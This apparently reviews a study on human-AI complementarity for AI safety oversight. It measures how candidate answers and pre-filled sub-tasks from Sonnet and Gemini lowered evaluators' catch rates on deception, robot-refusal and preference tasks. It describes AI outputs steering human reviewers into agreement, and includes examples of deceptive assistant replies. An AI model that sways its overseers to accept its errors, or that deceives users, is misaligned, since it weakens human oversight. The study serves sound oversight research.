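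People without help answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 65.3% correctly. They often got different questions wrong. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%, almost 13 points more than Sonnet alone.

The researchers tested improved versions of the two kinds of help from the earlier study. Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order and without showing its confidence. Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into sub-tasks, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. It also had to explain how each sub-task related to the original question, so that the purpose wouldn't get lost again. The table compares people with and without each kind of help. The overruling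 rates and the selector's scores with help are derived from the published figures.

| | Candidate answers, compared with Sonnet | Sub-tasks, compared with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Overruling rate | 24% → 16% | 22% → 11% |
| Catch rate | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Perfect selector's score | 78.0% → 72.4% | 76.6% → 71.4% |

With the sub-tasks, people became more accurate overall but caught far fewer of the AI's mistakes, as in the made-up example at the start of this section. The candidate answers lowered the catch rate by about as much without improving accuracy.

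The effect of help varied widely between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on 120 questions about bias and fairness, where unassisted people did very badly. But on detailed plans that a robot should have refused, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with sub-tasks. Accuracy rose on the safe plans because people with help approved more plans of both kinds, which is a problem for a safety check.

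These comparisons were not randomised. The researchers recruited people for each condition separately during July and August 2026, and their records don't show random assignment. On the robot tasks, only 11 people made all the unassisted judgements and 43 made those with sub-tasks, so a few unusually careful people could account for some of the difference.

Differences in ability alone probably don't explain the overall pattern, though. If the people who got help had simply been less able, they would have done worse on all the questions. Instead, with both kinds of help, they did worse where the AI was wrong and better where it was right. They might have been more trusting to begin with, but it seems much more likely that the help made them agree with the AI.

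The researchers reported two errors of their own, which are another reason for caution. Their initial results included older unassisted data, so some questions had roughly seven unassisted judgements instead of three. Larger groups vote more accurately, so this made assistance look harmful. On a set of questions about world cultures, the software silently discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because people hadn't typed them in the expected format, which made assistance look useful. The team corrected both errors, but either could have led to a confident and wrong conclusion about whether assistance works.

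### Why people missed mistakes they could have caught

People often didn't choose the correct answer even when it was listed. On a set of questions about deceptive messages, when Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong but another was right, only 11% of those who picked a listed candidate chose the right one. On a set that asked which of two replies a user had preferred, 16% did. Both sets offered two possible answers, so picking at random would have succeeded about half the time.

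The candidate answers were shown in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, but the wording of the reasons probably showed which one Sonnet preferred. In one conversation, a user asked how common eating disorders were in their demographic group, and an AI assistant gave an answer that was correct only for men. When the user asked about their own gender, the assistant replied that it had no information about it. This reply was deceptive, and all three people without help said so. One of Sonnet's candidate answers described the reply as "truthful", while the other said only that "one could argue" the assistant had implied the user was male. Two of the three people who saw these candidates wrongly chose the one that called the reply truthful.

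In a case about insider trading, three unassisted people correctly judged that an AI agent's report was not deceptive. Three others who saw Sonnet's candidates all got it wrong. They were less confident on average than the unassisted group, so they may have had doubts that were not enough to change their answers.

The sub-tasks left people mostly reviewing the AI's work, which the method was supposed to avoid. On the questions about world cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers in advance, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. In one case, Gemini had to compare two replies to a worried user. It wrote several questions, such as which reply was more empathetic, and answered them itself. All its answers favoured the reply it preferred, and all three people agreed with it. Three people working without help had chosen the other reply, which the original user also preferred.

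Splitting a question into steps can also lead people away from a right answer that the AI already has. In one question, participants had to name a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain musician and 60 years after a certain producer. Gemini's answer was correct, but the interface showed only the steps. The three participants each received a different starting point for the chain of birth years, and each reached a different wrong director.

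The assistants were also weaker than they needed to be because they couldn't search the web, while the models the researchers used as the standard of comparison could on the two sets of factual questions. On one of these sets, candidate answers from the assistant lowered people's accuracy by 26 points. An assistant with web access might have done much less harm. The lack of web access doesn't explain the falls in accuracy on deception and robot safety, where searching would have been of little use.

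Finally, a system that combines the two sets of answers needs a way to choose between them when they differ, and the available signals were poor. One test of a confidence score is to pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and see how often the right one has the higher score. A useless score would rank the right answer higher half the time. Sonnet's stated confidence ranked it higher 73% of the time and Gemini's 68%, while the level of agreement among people did so 64% of the time. In Xu and colleagues' data on deception, no measure of the AI's confidence did noticeably better than 50%. The AI was often confidently wrong, and a rule that consults people only when the AI is unsure would not have consulted them in those cases.

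The researchers tried 260 combinations of question sets, confidence scores and types of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. The best simple rules for combining Sonnet with unassisted people gained about one point out of a possible 12 across all the test questions. On the robot tasks, the AI sometimes gave the same wrong answer all five times. The rule treated this consistency as certainty and discarded 39 correct human judgements.

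### Whether the unused opportunity is real

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* presents the gap between 65.3% and 78.0% as a large opportunity for better methods. The size of the gap is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a perfect selector's score includes lucky guesses. If all the questions had been yes-or-no, coin flips would have been right on about half of Sonnet's mistakes. A perfect selector choosing between Sonnet's answers and the coin's would then have scored about 83%, which is higher than it scored with people's answers. No real system could reach that score using the coin, because nothing distinguishes its lucky answers from its wrong ones.

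The researchers also chose tasks that left room for improvement. They generally required an AI model to score below 70% in a preliminary test, and the most common reason for rejecting a set of questions was that AI already did too well on it. There could be much less room for improvement in ordinary oversight work.

There are better reasons to think that people made a real contribution. When only one of the two, people or the AI, was right, people were right 45% of the time. Coin flips on yes-or-no questions would have been right 35% of the time in such cases. People also corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of questions, despite being less accurate than Gemini overall. Across the test questions, always picking the right answer when either source had it would have scored 74.9% with the two AI models, and 78% to 79% with people and either model. Some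 of this advantage may again be luck, because random mistakes overlap less than systematic ones. But it fits the earlier finding that AI models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes.

The most convincing evidence is that some disagreements followed a pattern. On robot tasks with clearly specified actions, people refused and Sonnet accepted in 63 cases, and the people were right in 48. In the insider-trading cases, Sonnet labelled 35 reports deceptive that people did not, and the people were right about 31. Luck would rarely produce results this lopsided, and a system could apply rules like "refuse if the people refuse" without knowing the right answer in advance.

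Such rules may not carry over to new tasks. Xu and colleagues had found, for example, that people were good at noticing when an AI assistant was manipulating somebody socially, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats. The later study turned these patterns into written instructions for a language model, which read each question and decided whether a person or the AI should answer it. On average, this did about one point worse than using the AI for everything, a difference that could have been chance. The rules improved results on deceptive messages and worsened them on world cultures.

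The evidence is fairly strong that people knew things the AI didn't, but much weaker that anybody can reliably identify when they did. Assistance made this harder because it removed some of the useful disagreements before any rule could pick them out. When a rule chose between Sonnet's answers and those of people who had seen its candidate answers, the combined answers were still 7.2 points less accurate on the questions Sonnet got wrong than when the people were unassisted.

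Two remedies seem worth trying first. One is to show evaluators evidence without conclusions, as in the fact-checking experiment, though nobody has yet shown that this works for judging deception or dangerous plans. The other is to have evaluators record their own judgement before they see any advice. This preserves a record of any disagreement even if the person later defers to the AI, and a decision rule could then use the original answer. It would also let researchers compare the same person's catch rate before and after the help, instead of comparing separate groups.
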